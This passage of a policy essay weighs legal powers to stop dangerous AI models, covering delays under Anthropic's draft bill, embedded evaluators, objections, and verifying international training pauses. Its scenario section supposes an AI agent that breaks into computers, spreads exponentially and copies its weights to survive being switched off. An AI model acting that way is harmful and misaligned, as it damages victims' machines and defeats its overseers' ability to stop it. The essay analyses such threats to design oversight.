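Amodei called his principles an early outline, and their effect would depend on how Congress defined the thresholds. The earlier draft may change too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise it after safety advocates protested. Much of their anger was about the wording that would override state laws. Calvin thought this wording would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is now. Anthropic's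 head of federal affairs conceded that it was "not precise enough".

### A danger that spreads in hours

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a computer and uses it to attack others, and the number of infected computers doubles every three hours. The table shows how many would be infected before a stop took effect. The 72 hours and the ten working days come from the October draft and EU law, and the other times for government action are guesses.

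| Route | Time from warning to stop | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows a procedure like OpenAI's | About 1 hour | 1 |
| An agency uses an emergency power | 12 hours | 16 |
| Anthropic's draft, with everyone hurrying | 1 day | 256 |
| Anthropic's draft, with the evaluator taking the full 72 hours to report and Commerce and the court a day each | 5 days | Every vulnerable machine |
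| The EU's usual ten working days for a response | At least 2 weeks | Every vulnerable machine |

Even then, switching off the model won't stop the attack if the agent has copied the weights elsewhere. Malicious software can also spread far faster than in the example. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

No official can act in ten minutes, so for dangers that develop that fast, the law should require the developer to have a working off switch and to use it without waiting for permission. The government's power then matters mainly when a company refuses to stop or wants to restart too soon.

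For those cases, requiring a court order causes unnecessary delay. Other regulators act first and face court review afterwards. The FAA can ground an aircraft type by emergency order, and California suspended Cruise's permits without a court order. After depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, California's banking regulator closed the bank the next morning.

An AI law could let an agency order a stop that expires after seven days unless a judge extends it. Under Anthropic's draft, the dangerous model keeps running if the court is slow. With an expiring order, the company loses at most a week if the agency was wrong, and the agency has to go to court quickly to keep the stop in place. Federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within a day, which would narrow the difference between the two approaches if the final bill allowed them.

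Speed matters much less before release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the month before its planned launch, which would have left time for a hearing. If the law also required approval before release, a slow decision would delay the product instead of exposing the public to the risk.

### Evaluators inside the company

An agency can't use any of these powers until it learns about the danger. Periodic assessments may miss a problem for months, and the October draft's 72-hour clock starts only when an evaluator finishes an assessment.

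Amodei proposes instead to require embedded evaluators like those Anthropic has already let in. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. A law would prevent a company from ending the evaluators' access when their findings became inconvenient, and could require the evaluators to report those findings to the government.

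Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Embedded evaluators therefore need someone who must respond to their warnings by a deadline, and a stop should follow if the company does nothing.

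Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The ban on results-based pay wouldn't prevent this, because companies would still rehire lenient evaluators. The government could instead charge the companies a fee and assign the evaluators itself.

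### Objections to a power to stop

The order against Fable 5 is the best argument that governments would abuse such a power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any regulatory choke point would eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. It preferred that companies voluntarily share new models with the Commerce Department's testing centre a few weeks before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024.

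The risk is real, but leaving the law as it is doesn't remove it, because the government issued that order without any AI statute. A statute could make abuse harder to hide by requiring published thresholds, written reasons and a quick review by a judge. An administration could still enforce the rules more strictly against companies it disliked, though giving the decision to an independent agency would help with that. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic's draft showed that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. That fear is understandable after June, but it is a better reason to limit political discretion than to require proof of an imminent disaster.

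Officials also usually know less about a model than its developer does, so they might stop safe models and miss dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would narrow this gap. In a few fields the government may know more than the developer. The NSA, for example, can test a model against classified hacking methods that no company has seen. A government could also require the developer to prove that its model is safe enough. This would leave most technical judgements to the developer, but officials would still have to recognise a bad argument.

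Stratfor raised a different concern, that restrictions on American models could slow US innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. A ban on selling a dangerous model gives a developer little reason to move, because it can apply to every model sold in the country, wherever the company is based. The EU's rules already work this way. A ban on training is easier to escape, but moving a large project requires data centres, electricity and chips, and the United States can refuse to export the chips. The loss to foreign rivals also depends on how long a stop lasts. If the American lead over China is six to 12 months, a stop of a few weeks would use up little of it, but a year-long stop could use up all of it.

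The objection about reporting is the most serious, because a power to stop a release is useless if companies hide the evidence. Suppose a report has a 30% chance of leading to a stop that would cost the company $200 million. Reporting would then cost the company an expected $60 million, while California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, so reporting would be cheaper than staying silent if the chance of getting caught were above 10%.

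Besides imposing larger fines, an AI law could spare a company from punishment for a fault that it reports promptly, while still allowing the government to stop the model. In US aviation, pilots can similarly report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI company would still bear the cost of a stop, so the law would also need protected staff or embedded evaluators who could report the fault if the company didn't.

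### A stop across countries

Other countries can easily check whether a government has withdrawn a model from its market, because anyone in that market can try to use the model. It is much harder to check that nobody is training a dangerous model.

An agreement between countries to pause training would need a common trigger, a body to confirm when it had been met, a list of the large data centres, and a way to check what those centres were doing. It would also need a response to cheating and a shared condition for restarting. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but has warned that compliance would be difficult to verify. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could help both countries recognise an emergency, but neither could use it to confirm that the other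 had stopped training.

A large data centre is hard to hide. If an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellite images could show the building, and power companies would know how much electricity it used.

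What the chips are doing is much easier to hide. A data centre that trains a model can look much the same from outside as one that serves customers. Even an inspector inside could confuse the two, because training by reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on tasks, as a commercial service does. Inspecting the software would reveal more, but it could expose company or military secrets.

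A country could also split the run among ten sites of 14 megawatts each, which would be easier to pass off as ordinary data centres. But if inspectors visited 20 of the country's 200 data centres at random each month, their monthly chance of visiting at least one secret site would rise from 10% with a single site to 66% with ten. Better algorithms would also make cheating easier. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that once took 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 after two years.

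Better verification may be possible. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. This would work only in countries that admitted inspectors and only on chips with the right security features, so the checks would miss chips already in use without those features for years.

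A shared stop can be worthwhile even with imperfect verification, as long as inspectors can detect a secret training run before it produces a model that gives the cheat a decisive advantage. If a run takes 29 days and inspectors usually need 60 to find it, the other side will probably learn of it only after the model is finished. If inspectors usually need ten, the other side can resume its own training when the cheat is about a third of the way through.
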